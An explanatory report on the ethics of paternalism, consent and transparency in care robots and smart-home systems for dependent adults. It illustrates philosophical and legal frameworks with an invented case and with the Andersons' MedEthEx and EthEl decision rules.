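# Paternalism, consent and transparency in machines that care for dependent adults

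## Care machines, dependent adults and what paternalism means

A care machine is a robot, monitor or home system that looks after a person. Many of the people who live with one are dependent adults, who need help from others with daily living because of age, illness or disability. Many of them have lost none of their mental abilities. Care machines remind people to take their tablets, watch for falls, lift and carry, keep them company and call for help. Much of this happens in the person's own home, often when nobody else is there.

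Paternalism means interfering with a person against their will, on the ground that this will benefit or protect them. Philosophers have mostly debated paternalism by governments, doctors and relatives, and lawyers have built rules about consent and mental capacity around the same cases. Those rules fit care machines awkwardly, because a machine can interfere in very small ways many times a day, and whoever chose its settings may live hours away or work for a company the dependent adult has never heard of.

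### Machines in use

The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) divides care robots by what people use them for: help with daily activities, monitoring of behaviour or health, and company. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025) more broadly separates robots that fetch, carry and lift from robots that interact with people socially. Its examples of social robots include Giraff, which connects an older person with relatives or carers at a distance, and Pepper, a talking humanoid that can serve in care facilities as a fitness instructor or storyteller. The best-known companion robot is probably PARO, a robotic seal designed for people to stroke. The Japanese government already subsidises care facilities that buy robots.

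Both documents give an incomplete picture of care machines in 2026. When the Commission wrote, care robots that learn and work largely without human control had yet to be developed, and it found almost no studies of older people's daily life with robots. Leineweber and colleagues searched the literature in early 2023. Their definition of a robot also requires a movable body, which excludes the voice assistants that many households now use to control lights, heating and door locks. A voice assistant can look after someone just as PARO can, and it may well have more power over the person who lives with it.

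How a machine can affect a person without their consent depends on its type and what it is connected to. A medication reminder mostly interrupts the person. The Bioethics Commission, following Ienca and colleagues, treats freedom from unwanted reminders and alarms as a distinct kind of privacy, alongside control over one's information, physical space and decisions. A dispenser that logs a missed dose and reports it to the person's daughter also affects their control over information. Home sensors mainly affect this kind of privacy. The Commission expects that a care robot will record around the clock how someone eats, sleeps and exercises, and visitors will be recorded too. People who think they are in private may not realise they are being recorded.

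Companion robots influence people through their feelings. Some people take the robot for a real companion, and Leineweber and colleagues report that this risk may be greatest for people with dementia. Physical assistants can overrule the person. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) point out in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* that a robotic wheelchair has a high capacity to override a user who depends on it to get about. A conversational agent that runs a home can combine all of these. Once connected to the cooker, the front door, the telephone and the medicine cabinet, it can switch things off, keep a door shut, leave a call unanswered or pass on what its microphones pick up.

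The Commission discusses invented examples from Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) in which a robot turns off a hot plate that someone has left on, stops an older person from climbing on a shaky chair, takes away fattening food, or prevents a third glass of wine. Most readers will accept the hot plate example and object to the wine one, but the Commission is more concerned with whether the person agreed to the restriction and can change it. This is hard to ensure, since makers of earlier assistive technology had great trouble building devices that users could easily adapt to changing needs.

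People still have good reasons to want these machines. Some would apparently rather have a robot than a human help with intimate care. In a story the Commission repeats, a man asked for a urine bottle for an hour and a half, and his nurse told his wife not to worry because the staff would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair that takes a person to the toilet on demand would spare them such a wait.

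### María and Matthew

María recently had a stroke, and her memory, eyesight and balance have suffered. She lives alone and is at risk of a second stroke, but she refuses to let a nurse visit or to move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea and insists she can take care of herself.

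Ghosh and colleagues, who describe this case, think that even the robot's presence would be paternalistic if Matthew imposed it, as would every alert it sent without his mother's consent. They want mother and son to decide together, but leave open what should happen if the two cannot agree. They also ask whether Matthew is overprotecting her out of prejudice about disability.

The rest of the story is this report's extension of their example. Suppose Matthew installs the robot anyway. Over the next ten years María's memory declines, and he connects more and more of the house to the system, until it controls her locks, medicines, calls and visitors. Each step seems small and sensible to him at the time, and nobody ever decides that the machine should be in charge of María's life.

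### What counts as paternalism

The most useful analysis for this purpose is Gerald Dworkin's, which he gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, if

1. the act or omission interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy;
2. the other has not consented to it;
3. the first party does it only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or in some way promote the other's interests, values or good.

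Dworkin finds the first condition the trickiest. Force clearly meets it, as do lying and withholding information that someone has a right to. But he is unsure about a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. A medicine cabinet that stays shut until the next dose is due seems a very similar case.

The second condition covers more than acting against someone's will, because a person who has no idea what others are doing to her has not consented to it. Ghosh and colleagues define a robot as mediating paternalism when it takes part in an action meant to benefit users who either do not want the benefit or are unaware of the aim. The robot's alerts are therefore paternalistic even if María never learns about them. *Internal and External Paternalism* contains an even broader definition, which also covers limiting someone's liberty with indifference to her values or preferences.

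The third condition concerns motives, and real motives are mixed. Matthew wants his mother to be safe, but he also wants peace of mind. The company that sells the system may want fewer complaints from worried relatives. To the extent that his peace of mind or the company's convenience explains a particular setting, the setting is not paternalistic, and nobody can defend it by appealing to María's good. Machine paternalism is paternalistic interference that a care machine carries out without a human directing the particular act. The robot itself has no motives, and philosophers dispute whether something without intentions can be paternalistic in the full sense. Ghosh and colleagues use the term "robot-mediated" paternalism to keep attention on the designers.

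A nudge is much gentler than a lock. It steers a choice by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea with the economist Richard Thaler, counts reminders and warnings as nudges, so an ordinary medication reminder would be one too.

Paternalists are either hard or soft. In the usual example, a man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and the person who sees him cannot warn him because they share no language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes permissible to stop him even then.

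The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave soft paternalism its best-known form. On his account, when people are not acting fully voluntarily, others may step in to supply information or point out a flaw in their reasoning, but must respect any voluntary choice they then make. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the doctrine a little differently, as the view that paternalism is justifiable only when the person did not choose the restricted action in a substantially voluntary way. The difference matters in dementia. In the bridge case, it takes a minute to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily. In María's tenth year with the robot, a finding that her choices about medicines are no longer voluntary could justify interfering with them for the rest of her life, and Arneson's version of soft paternalism does not rule that out.

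Dworkin separates mistakes about facts from disagreements about values. In his terms, weak paternalism permits interference with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends. Strong paternalism also permits interference with ends that others think confused or irrational. María is wrong about a fact if she believes that nobody has a second stroke, but she may have all her facts right and still prefer risking a night on the kitchen floor to having her son watch her.

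The classic case for leaving her alone comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which allows society to compel a person only to prevent harm to others and holds that the person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, an early essay with the same title as his encyclopedia entry, finds two kinds of argument in Mill. One is the utilitarian argument that people usually know their own good better than others do and care about it more, so interference tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin replies that this can only establish a presumption against interference. Anyone who could reliably identify the exceptions would be free to interfere in them, and a company could easily claim that its software can identify them.

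Mill's other argument rests on the value of free choice itself. He thought a person's way of laying out their life is best because it is their own. Better prediction does not weaken this argument. Dworkin holds that the argument still allows some paternalism, and Mill himself would not let people contract themselves into slavery, because that one choice would end their freedom to make later ones.

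Mill was writing about adults of sound mind. For children, he reversed the burden of proof and put it on those who object to interference. Who bears the burden in an adult's case therefore depends largely on how one decides whether that adult's mind is sound enough.

### Capacity, consent and deciding for others

Lawyers and clinicians approach this through capacity, which is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information for a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. The wording follows the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales. Section 1 of the Act requires people to presume that a person has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and forbids them to infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. Age, appearance or a medical condition alone does not establish incapacity either. A person who can retain the relevant information only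 briefly may still be able to decide, which is important for someone with María's memory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, almost everyone in the field now accepts that a person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. Medication may leave a patient confused in the morning and clear by the afternoon, and someone with moderate dementia may cope at home but not among strangers. Each decision still needs a yes-or-no verdict on capacity, because somebody must have the final say. María might be unable to manage a complicated set of tablets but able to refuse a visitor. A single software setting that marked her as lacking capacity would be wrong most of the time.

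Most theorists look for four abilities: making a choice known, understanding, appreciation and reasoning. Appreciation is the least obvious. The encyclopedia describes an elderly woman with gangrenous feet who could repeat that her surgeons wanted to amputate and feared for her life, but who then talked about what she would do once her feet had healed. She knew the facts but did not believe that they applied to her. A machine that tested only her recall of the facts would have passed her. An unusual choice does not show that someone lacks these abilities. A dialysis patient who would rather die than continue treatment may have reasoned soundly, so clinicians try to judge how people decide rather than what they choose. Philosophers still argue about whether riskier choices should require a higher level of ability.

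Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who has capacity and has been told what matters to the decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in an adult's body or private sphere is, roughly, impermissible without it, even if the intervention would help, unless others are in severe danger. The doctrine comes from medicine, where the intervention often involves touching the patient. A doctor who examines a man for testicular cancer without his consent seriously wrongs him, while a doctor who studies a mole on his cheek from across the desk may not wrong him at all. Care machines look at people far more than they touch them, but they do so in people's bedrooms. Because the home is among the most private spheres, the doctrine presumably applies to a camera there.

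People who cannot give valid consent can still assent or dissent, meaning that they accept or refuse something in words or through their behaviour. Their dissent can matter even when their consent would not be valid. According to the encyclopedia, this is often true of interventions in the body.

When María lacks capacity for a decision, a proxy with authority to decide for her can use one of two standards. Substituted judgment means deciding as she would have decided. Best interests means deciding what would be good for her, which courts and doctors have often understood generically as comfort, health and freedom from pain. If María had prized her solitude for fifty years, Matthew might turn the alerts off under substituted judgment but would keep them on under a generic view of her interests. The orthodox ranking in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute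 Decision-Making* puts any written instructions of hers first, then substituted judgment, and best interests only where too little is known about her values. The ranking is harder to apply when a person's interests change with her illness, because what she wanted before and what she seems to want now may conflict.

English law uses a best-interests standard, but the difference is smaller than the name suggests. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, whoever decides must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her if she had capacity. Anyone who restrains her must also reasonably believe that this is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Restricting someone's movement counts as restraint whether or not she resists, so a lock that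 kept María indoors at night would have to meet these conditions even if she never tried the handle.

### Two questions and five positions

One question is when the machine may act against María's wishes. Another is what Matthew, the company and the machine must ask her and tell her. The second question concerns consent and transparency, which means making known what a care machine is, what it records, what it does and why, in a form its audience can use. The two questions need separate answers, because Matthew could explain the night lock to María in full and still have no right to fit it.

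Some writers hold that María's refusal settles the matter while she has capacity, and that her disability is no reason to doubt her capacity. Others weigh the refusal against the harm it may do, and would allow a slight interference to prevent a grave injury. A more recent proposal is that the machine should act on María's values as it has learned them over the years, even when she can no longer state them. Others think it matters who or what overrides her, so a human carer in the room may sometimes do what a machine may not. A last group is concerned less with single acts than with control over her surroundings. They object to domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will and that one cannot check, even if it is used kindly.

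## Putting the person's own choice first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, hold that a care machine should normally do what its user wants, even when something else would be safer. They developed this view for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot to live with older people. Care-O-bot fetches and carries things, gives reminders, detects falls and learns its user's routine. It can also tell its user from visitors and gives the user's orders more weight. The project was intended for people who are frail and often isolated but have decision-making capacity.

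### Six values and their order

Sorell and Draper want the design of such a robot to promote six values:

- autonomy, which is setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them;
- independence, which is carrying out those goals without needing other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, which is having the means to reach them;
- safety, which is being able to avoid pain and harm easily;
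- privacy, which is being able to do all this unobserved;
- social connectedness, which is regular contact with friends and family, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

A person can be autonomous without being independent, though people easily confuse the two. Sorell and Draper give the example of a man who chooses to be a sailor but can go to sea only if a shipping company hires him. He is autonomous because the choice is his own, but he would be independent only if he had a boat. María is in the same position if she decides what to eat and the robot has to bring it. She may still decide what happens even if she needs help with almost every task.

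The case for putting autonomy first starts from how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may rely on his daughter for meals and laundry, and she may dislike the woman he is seeing, but hardly anyone thinks the daughter should decide whether he sees her. Anyone who would treat him differently at eighty has to explain what about old age makes him less able to run his own life. Stiffness and forgetfulness are not enough, because plenty of younger people are immobile or forgetful and nobody takes their decisions away. Frailty and isolation might still give others a reason to step in, but a robot that compensates for them weakens that reason. So carers have to justify any claim to know about an older person's life or to veto her decisions.

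The argument is convincing, but it only shows that older people should get the same treatment as everyone else. Equal treatment can still be paternalistic, as seat-belt laws are when they override the wishes of drivers of every age. A hard paternalist who would overrule a reckless forty-year-old can therefore accept the argument and still overrule María.

Sorell and Draper rank autonomy above safety. They accept that autonomy must sometimes give way when a person's life is in danger, but they don't think this makes safety the supreme value, because many threats to safety end in minor harm. In their view, someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should be free to get up and walk, and to switch off the robot's prompts about the frame. They admit that a fall which is minor at 45 may be serious at 90. Still, they want a high threshold for interference, though they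 don't say how high, because a robot that reacted to every risk would leave a frail person with very few choices.

Social contact is usually good for people's health, but it ranks below autonomy because it can also expose them to meddling, and because most adults choose their own company. If María dislikes everyone available, she may choose to see nobody.

### Who decides what counts as an emergency

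Some monitoring services let staff at a distant centre decide when to send help. Sorell and Draper would rather let the user decide, if she is competent. They think a sensor that detects an overflowing bath or a missed tablet should alert her first, although other writers would have the machine assess how dangerous the missed tablet is. She can then deal with the problem, ignore it or press an alarm that she wears. If she falls and thinks she can cope, nobody needs to come. If a pipe bursts, the robot may turn off the water, but it should then ask her, not her relatives, what to do next.

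Privacy supports this arrangement, because people learn what they can still do by trying things when nobody is looking. After her stroke, María might practise the stairs on her own, but she might well not bother if the machine messaged Matthew every time she stumbled.

A robot should not always follow the user's choice. In a case Sorell and Draper take from Sharkey and Sharkey, a user tells a lifting robot to drop them from a high balcony. The robot should refuse even if the user has thought it through, because a robot normally cannot tell whether they have. It should also stop what it is doing if the user falls or their vital signs suddenly change. A human helper who respected the user's autonomy would do the same. A soft paternalist could accept both exceptions, since the robot is in much the same position as the onlooker at the damaged bridge, who cannot find out what the other man knows.

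Another exception is harder to reconcile with putting the person's own choice first. Sorell and Draper say that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall to a carer or a medical centre against the user's wishes, but they do not say when. If María is lying on the kitchen floor, fully conscious, and tells the robot to leave her alone, it is unclear whether she gets to decide if this is an emergency.

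The framework also allows some gentle pressure. The robot might refuse to fetch things that a user could fetch herself, so that she keeps moving, and this may be acceptable if she agreed to it when the robot arrived. Roboticists in Siena designed a face for Care-O-bot's screen that shows displeasure when the user is impatient. Older people may not like this much, but Sorell and Draper think it might still be justified as a kind of therapy if the designers have consulted groups of older people. This concession is surprising, because if María never agreed to let a robot correct her manners, consulting other people her age does little to justify it.

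### What older people and carers thought

In *Ethical dimensions of human-robot interactions in the care of older people*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues report on 21 focus groups in the UK, France and the Netherlands. The 123 participants were older people, informal carers such as relatives, and paid carers. They discussed four invented stories in which people disagree about how to use a robot. In the first, Frank used to love fishing, and his daughter wants his robot to introduce him to an online forum about it. In the second, Nina's robot reacts badly when she is rude. In the third, Louis falls often but will not let his robot tell his family, who also want to stop him using it to gamble. In the fourth, a robot urges a woman to walk and take her medicine, and visiting health staff can see whether she complied.

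Participants mostly looked for a compromise first. One suggested letting Frank try the forum briefly and stopping if he disliked it. Another was willing to pretend to press the wrong button, so that Frank would find the forum as if by chance. Some participants assumed that the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived and should now stick to them.

The groups differed over what to do when compromise failed. Older people tended to think the older person's wishes should take priority. Informal carers tended to accept that they might have to give in, but paid carers were less willing to give in. One paid carer would have told Louis that fall alerts were the bare minimum, and that the carers could not go on supporting him at home without them. Louis might well agree to the alerts after hearing that, but it would be hard to call his consent freely given.

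The predominant view in every group was that the robot should get help after a fall, whatever Louis wanted. Participants would let him choose whom it called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited. One paid carer suggested that it call once he had not moved from the spot for ten minutes. Overriding him conflicts with the idea that a competent user decides what counts as an emergency. In most other conflicts, participants gave autonomy priority, and many were uneasy about a machine that tried to change how someone lives. They thought a person could coax and negotiate in ways a robot could not. Some worried that endless reminders would wear people down, or that the woman in the fourth story would become dehydrated if her robot tried to make her walk by refusing to fetch her a drink.

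Draper and colleagues analysed the discussions partly by looking for passages that matched the six values, so it is not surprising that they found them. The result on falls is more informative because it was less favourable to the framework. The participants discussed only imagined cases, and people who had lived with a robot for a year might answer differently.

Carers also tended to expect older people to be stubborn and resist robots. Older participants, however, mostly did not question the robot's presence, and commented instead on which of its actions they would or would not like.

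### Prejudice in the design

Designers can make the same mistake as those carers. Voinea, Wangmo and Vică (2024), in *Paternalistic AI*, argue that prejudices about age get into care systems through designers' beliefs and the data the systems process. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Paternalistic AI*, a blog post about the paper, illustrates the problem with a thirty-year-old who comes home tired and takes a long bath. After half an hour, alarms go off and her family rings because sensors have alerted them that she is still in the bathroom. When she then pours a glass of wine, her digital assistant tells her to put it back and go to bed, or it will notify her family and her doctor. Many people accept similar treatment of eighty-year-olds, although most would find it intolerable at thirty.

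Voinea and her co-authors trace the difference to a mixed stereotype. People see older adults as warm and likeable but also as forgetful, fragile and incompetent. They feel pity and want to help, and the help easily becomes paternalistic. In the University of Sydney's *Can AI address the social health crisis in aged care?* (2025), Barbara Barbosa Neves, who studies AI for loneliness in aged care, warns that the technology may reinforce ageist stereotypes.

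Default settings are a problem for anyone who hopes to protect autonomy by making the robot obey its user, because someone has to choose them before the user has given any orders. For example, someone has to decide how long a user can stay in the bathroom before the robot raises an alarm. If the company picks thirty minutes because it imagines a frail and confused customer, María may have to explain her long baths for years. She could turn the alarm off, but only if she knew about the setting and could find it.

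Ghosh and colleagues make a parallel argument about disability. They call paternalism ableist when its only justification is that the person is disabled. Typical signs are unwanted help, treating adults like children, and assuming that they do not really know what they want. The authors look for it at three levels:

1. Structural factors are the inequalities of power between those involved, who include funders, clinicians, designers and disabled users.
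2. Design processes settle what benefit the robot should provide and how it should behave in order to provide it.
3. Interaction tensions arise when the robot itself interferes with what the user is doing.

The levels affect each other. Suppose that Matthew and an insurer pay for María's robot, and María has no say in its purpose. The designers then decide that the benefit is fewer falls, though she would rather have had help getting to choir practice. The important choices were made several years before the robot tells her to sit down. A robot can also be designed around a mistaken idea of the problem. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of stair-climbing wheelchairs, which are impressive but impractical and leave buildings inaccessible.

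They plan to turn the three levels into a checklist for designers, but they describe their work as ongoing and do not measure how common ableist paternalism is. Not every safety feature is a sign of prejudice, since María has had a stroke and is at risk of another. One way to tell prejudice from reasonable precaution is to ask whether the designers would fit the same feature for a thirty-year-old with the same risk. If not, they are probably responding to María's age.

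### When María's memory fails

Sorell and Draper say that ordinary forgetfulness does not put María outside their framework. Since a person can have capacity for some decisions and not others, the framework should also continue to cover the decisions she can still make. It offers very little guidance on decisions she cannot make, because the project assumed users with almost complete cognitive functioning.

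The rule that alerts go to the user first is hard to apply when the user's understanding comes and goes. In her tenth year with the robot, María hears an alarm from the bathroom and no longer knows what it means. Sorell and Draper would let an outsider give the instructions if she were incapacitated, but she is awake and talking, and she may understand the alarm tomorrow. Sorell and Draper also set aside the objection that a dependent person's choices can overburden her carers, partly because their users were only moderately disabled. That reason no longer applies to María, and her consent to the whole arrangement is now uncertain too.

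Defenders of relational autonomy reply that the framework starts from too solitary a picture of people. In their view, people form their values and carry out their decisions through relationships, so others can help someone remain autonomous. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, applies this to dementia. He thinks friends and family can help find out what a person wants, including what she can no longer express, and preserve her autonomy by acting on it. In his view, they must also take responsibility for their decisions by giving reasons for them. Much of this resembles substituted judgment, but Kropf describes it as a way for the person to stay autonomous rather than as a replacement for her autonomy.

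Kropf then asks how much of this a robot could do in early dementia, when people can mostly still talk and move about. Robots such as NAO and Pepper can respond to speech and, much less reliably, to gestures and facial expressions. If NAO tells a nurse that a resident needs the toilet, it helps to identify the resident's wish, and the nurse decides whether to act on it. If NAO goes with the resident itself, Kropf thinks it helps to preserve her autonomy, although it cannot hold her up. A robot can also keep answering the same question, whereas a human carer may stop after hearing it a hundred times.

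Kropf is less confident that a robot can give reasons. The idea may make no sense for a machine that follows its programming. But he also finds it quite plausible that a robot justifies itself well enough when it tells a nurse that it is walking down the hall with Ms X because she wanted to go. That explanation would not be enough in a serious disagreement. If María goes out on a January night and Matthew asks why the robot opened the door, the robot can report that she asked, but it cannot answer for having given her request so much weight.

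Kropf also defends some monitoring and intervention. He points out that a nurse who walks with a patient observes her too, and that people would accuse a nurse of neglect for letting a patient fall out of a chair. So he sees no reason to object when a machine intervenes, and he goes too far when he claims that this even strengthens relational autonomy. Preventing the fall may be right, but if the patient wanted to get up, the robot has protected her by overriding her choice, and calling the result autonomy hides that. He is also too relaxed about privacy. He argues that a robot programmed to keep secrets is less likely to disclose them than a person is, yet he also says that the processing inside these robots is hard to understand. Whoever controls the program can also change it.

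Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, also argues for a relational view but acknowledges the conflict. Li gives the example of a robot that stops someone from leaving a building. If she can no longer judge the danger, letting the robot decide may support her autonomy in one respect while restricting her freedom to decide in another. Li also argues for considering the care system around the robot and its user, including the autonomy of carers. A caregiver in a Suzhou nursing home told Li about a robot that dealt with urination and defecation. People had to lie still in one position, and the machine rubbed their skin. The staff were there to see that it was not working, and ended up doing the job themselves.

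A machine can therefore supply some of the support that relational autonomy requires by collecting María's wishes, passing them on and carrying some of them out. But it needs people who know what she cared about and will take responsibility for what it does, and María has few such people. She lives alone, she has turned the nurse away, and the relative most involved is the son who wanted the alerts.

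### Forty-five snacks in Barcelona

Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) provide some evidence of how a robot affects autonomy in practice. At a palliative care hospital in Barcelona, they studied nine patients aged 52 to 86 who could hardly move their upper bodies. A robotic arm fed each patient a dairy snack on five days, for a total of 45 meals. Three patients controlled the arm with a button, and three by looking at it and opening their mouths. The other three used a version that also talked.

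The patients had very little choice. At first they could have only skimmed yogurt, because custard ran off the spoon, and one man who asked for custard was given yogurt. A roboticist spent about twenty minutes adjusting the arm before each patient could eat, and eating half to three-quarters of a pot then took at least ten minutes. Sometimes seven or more people crowded into the shared room to watch. Yet the patients spoke very positively about what the robot did for their autonomy and well-being, with no noticeable difference between the versions they used.

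Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute this to the company the robot attracted. Grandchildren came to see it, and a hospital director dropped in on a patient who usually spent the day alone. They call this ability to connect with other people the robot's "heteronomy". The word usually means being subject to someone else's rule, but they use it to mean openness to others. An 86-year-old woman said she would like to go on eating with the robot, "with many people". When the interviewer asked whether she wanted many patients to have it or liked the visitors, she said she liked the visitors. An 83-year-old man was pleased that people counted on him for this kind of thing.

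The authors acknowledge that people often respond well to the attention they get in a study (the Hawthorne effect), but reply that attention and relationships are part of what they set out to explain. That reply is fair for well-being but weaker for autonomy, because the patients chose neither the food nor the size of the crowd, and enjoying company is different from deciding how to live. Two of the three authors belonged to the team that designed the robot. The study excluded people with dementia, so it cannot show whether a robot would support someone like María in her tenth year.

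At least one roboticist and one nursing assistant were present at every meal. A hospital that bought such a robot to save labour, so that its nursing assistants could be elsewhere, would lose much of what these patients liked about it.

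## Weighing a refusal against the harm it may do

Suppose María puts a pan on the hot plate, lies down and falls asleep. A machine that waits for her instructions will let the pan burn, and by the time Matthew reads an alert she may be dead. Turning off the hot plate barely inconveniences her, because she can turn it on again when she wakes up.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, expect that robots that help older people stay in their own homes will have to supervise them without a human operator. In their hot plate and chair examples, the robot might first give a warning, then turn off the cooker or gently restrain the person. They also ask whether a robot that could stop an older person from walking into heavy traffic should really stand by.

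The case for intervening is strongest when the harm would be permanent and the interference is brief. If María dies in a fire, she loses all her later choices, so anyone who values her autonomy has a reason to protect her from a fatal mistake. A fire may also kill her neighbours, and even Mill would let others prevent that. If nobody can make her home safe, she may also end up in an institution where she makes far fewer of her own decisions.

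The cooker is an easy case, though, because María never decided to leave it on. She would probably want it turned off, and a soft paternalist has no reason to object. But she does decide to climb on the chair, and the robot has to take hold of her body to stop her. Someone who approves of the robot turning off the cooker needs a further reason to let it grab her arm.

Sharkey and Sharkey warn that restraining people to keep them from harm could be "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". A smart home might lock the door when its sensors detect that someone is trying to leave her room. A robot might follow her outside and guide her back, which could become the equivalent of imprisonment without trial. They treat a robot that takes away fattening food as an extreme case. They also doubt that anyone can trust a robot's sensors and software to classify activities as dangerous. That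 doubt is reasonable when the danger is traffic, but better software would not settle the food case, because even an exact prediction of what the food will do to her would not show that anyone may take it away.

They prefer the example of a smart home that Orpwood and colleagues developed for one man with dementia. The team first kept detailed records of his behaviour and consulted his daughter and care workers. The system turned off the cooker and taps if he left them on for some time, but he could override it. If he went near the apartment door at night, he heard his daughter's recorded voice encouraging him to go back to bed. If he left anyway, the system alerted staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved.

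An override works well for cookers and taps, but it's much less useful when the problem is the person's refusal. If María won't take a tablet, there is nothing for her to switch back on, and the machine must either do something about her refusal or leave it alone.

### Scoring a refusal

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have worked on machine ethics since 2004. They start from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which bind us unless a stronger duty overrides them. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger. The Andersons call this the "decision principle problem" in Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, and they hoped a computer could help solve it by generalising from cases on which ethicists agree.

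Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe an advice program called MedEthEx. A health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. MedEthEx scores both actions on three duties from medical ethics:

- Nonmaleficence runs from −2, if the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, to +2, if it will probably prevent severe harm.
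- Beneficence runs from −2, if the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly, to +2, if this one probably will.
- Respect for autonomy is −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that the worker believes is not fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting one that the worker believes is.

A zero on either of the first two scales means the action makes no difference to harm or benefit. Autonomy has no −2 because neither action forces treatment on anyone. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is free enough from both outside pressures, such as lack of money, and internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fears.

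The team then gave the program four cases. They took the right answers from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from their own ethicist, whose views they say reflect a general consensus. The numbers below are the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | 4 | 4 | −3 | Accept |
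| A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | 0 | 2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | −2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, because he is resigned to being an outcast and, his doctor thinks, depressed | 0 | 4 | −2 | Try again |

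The program used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules to fit a set of examples. It began with a rule under which every action beats every other, and narrowed it until the rule gave the four right answers and excluded their opposites. Let H, B and A stand for one action's score minus the other's on harm prevention, benefit and autonomy. In the rule that MedEthEx learned, supersedes(action 1, action 2) is true, so that action 1 is ethically preferable, if at least one of these conditions holds:

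- A ≥ 3
- H ≥ −1 and B ≥ −3 and A ≥ −1
- H ≥ 1 and A ≥ −2
- B ≥ 3 and A ≥ −2

Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues count 18 possible cases of this dilemma, and the rule also covered the 14 that the program had not been given.

Under this rule, harm counts only when there is some doubt that the refusal is fully autonomous, which makes the rule a form of soft paternalism. When a refusal is fully autonomous, trying again always has an autonomy difference of −3. None of the rule's conditions allows that, so the worker must accept the refusal even if the patient will die.

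### How EthEl decides

By 2007, the Andersons had put the same rule into EthEl, a prototype that reminds older people to take their medicine. Unlike MedEthEx, which only advises a human, EthEl acts on its own results. An overseer, most likely a doctor, enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the drug could do and how many hours it would take to lose that benefit.

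EthEl uses these figures to raise the scores for reminding and lower the scores for not reminding as the delay grows. It issues a reminder once the rule ranks reminding higher. If the person ignores the reminder, EthEl compares notifying the overseer with not notifying in the same way, and it does not act on the refusal until notifying ranks higher. Notifying the overseer replaces the health worker's second attempt at persuasion.

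The Andersons later ran a principle of this kind on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and described it in Scientific American as a first demonstration. According to AZoRobotics, the robot would not press a patient who refused a painkiller, but if the drug was essential, it might insist or report the refusal to a human overseer.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* (2014), imagine a robot of this kind in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later. The robot accepts this because only a little comfort is at stake yet. It reminds him again when, according to his doctor, further delay would soon cause him a lot of pain. He ignores the reminder. The robot explains the problem, gets no answer, and goes to tell a nurse.

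### Two refused tablets

The following inputs are invented to illustrate EthEl's rule. María refuses a painkiller. Her doctor has entered no harm from missing it and a small benefit (1 point) that she will lose completely after five hours. On another day she refuses an essential drug. For this one the doctor has entered considerable harm (2 points) after ten hours and, for simplicity, no separate benefit. The scores rise steadily from the moment she refuses. Nobody has established that either refusal is fully autonomous, so A is −2 for notifying. Every point in favour of notifying is also a point against not notifying, so the differences between the two options grow twice as fast as the scores.

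| Hours since refusal | Painkiller: B | Result | Essential drug: H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | Accept | 0.4 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.8 | Accept | 0.8 | Accept |
| 3 | 1.2 | Accept | 1.2 | Notify |
| 5 | 2.0 | Accept | 2.0 | Notify |
| 10 | 2.0 | Accept | 4.0 | Notify |

EthEl never reports María's refusal of the painkiller, because a lost benefit must reach 3 before EthEl reports it, and this one never exceeds 2. It reports her refusal of the essential drug after two and a half hours, when the difference in harm reaches 1. If her refusal of the essential drug were fully autonomous, A would be −3 and EthEl should not notify anyone, even after ten hours.

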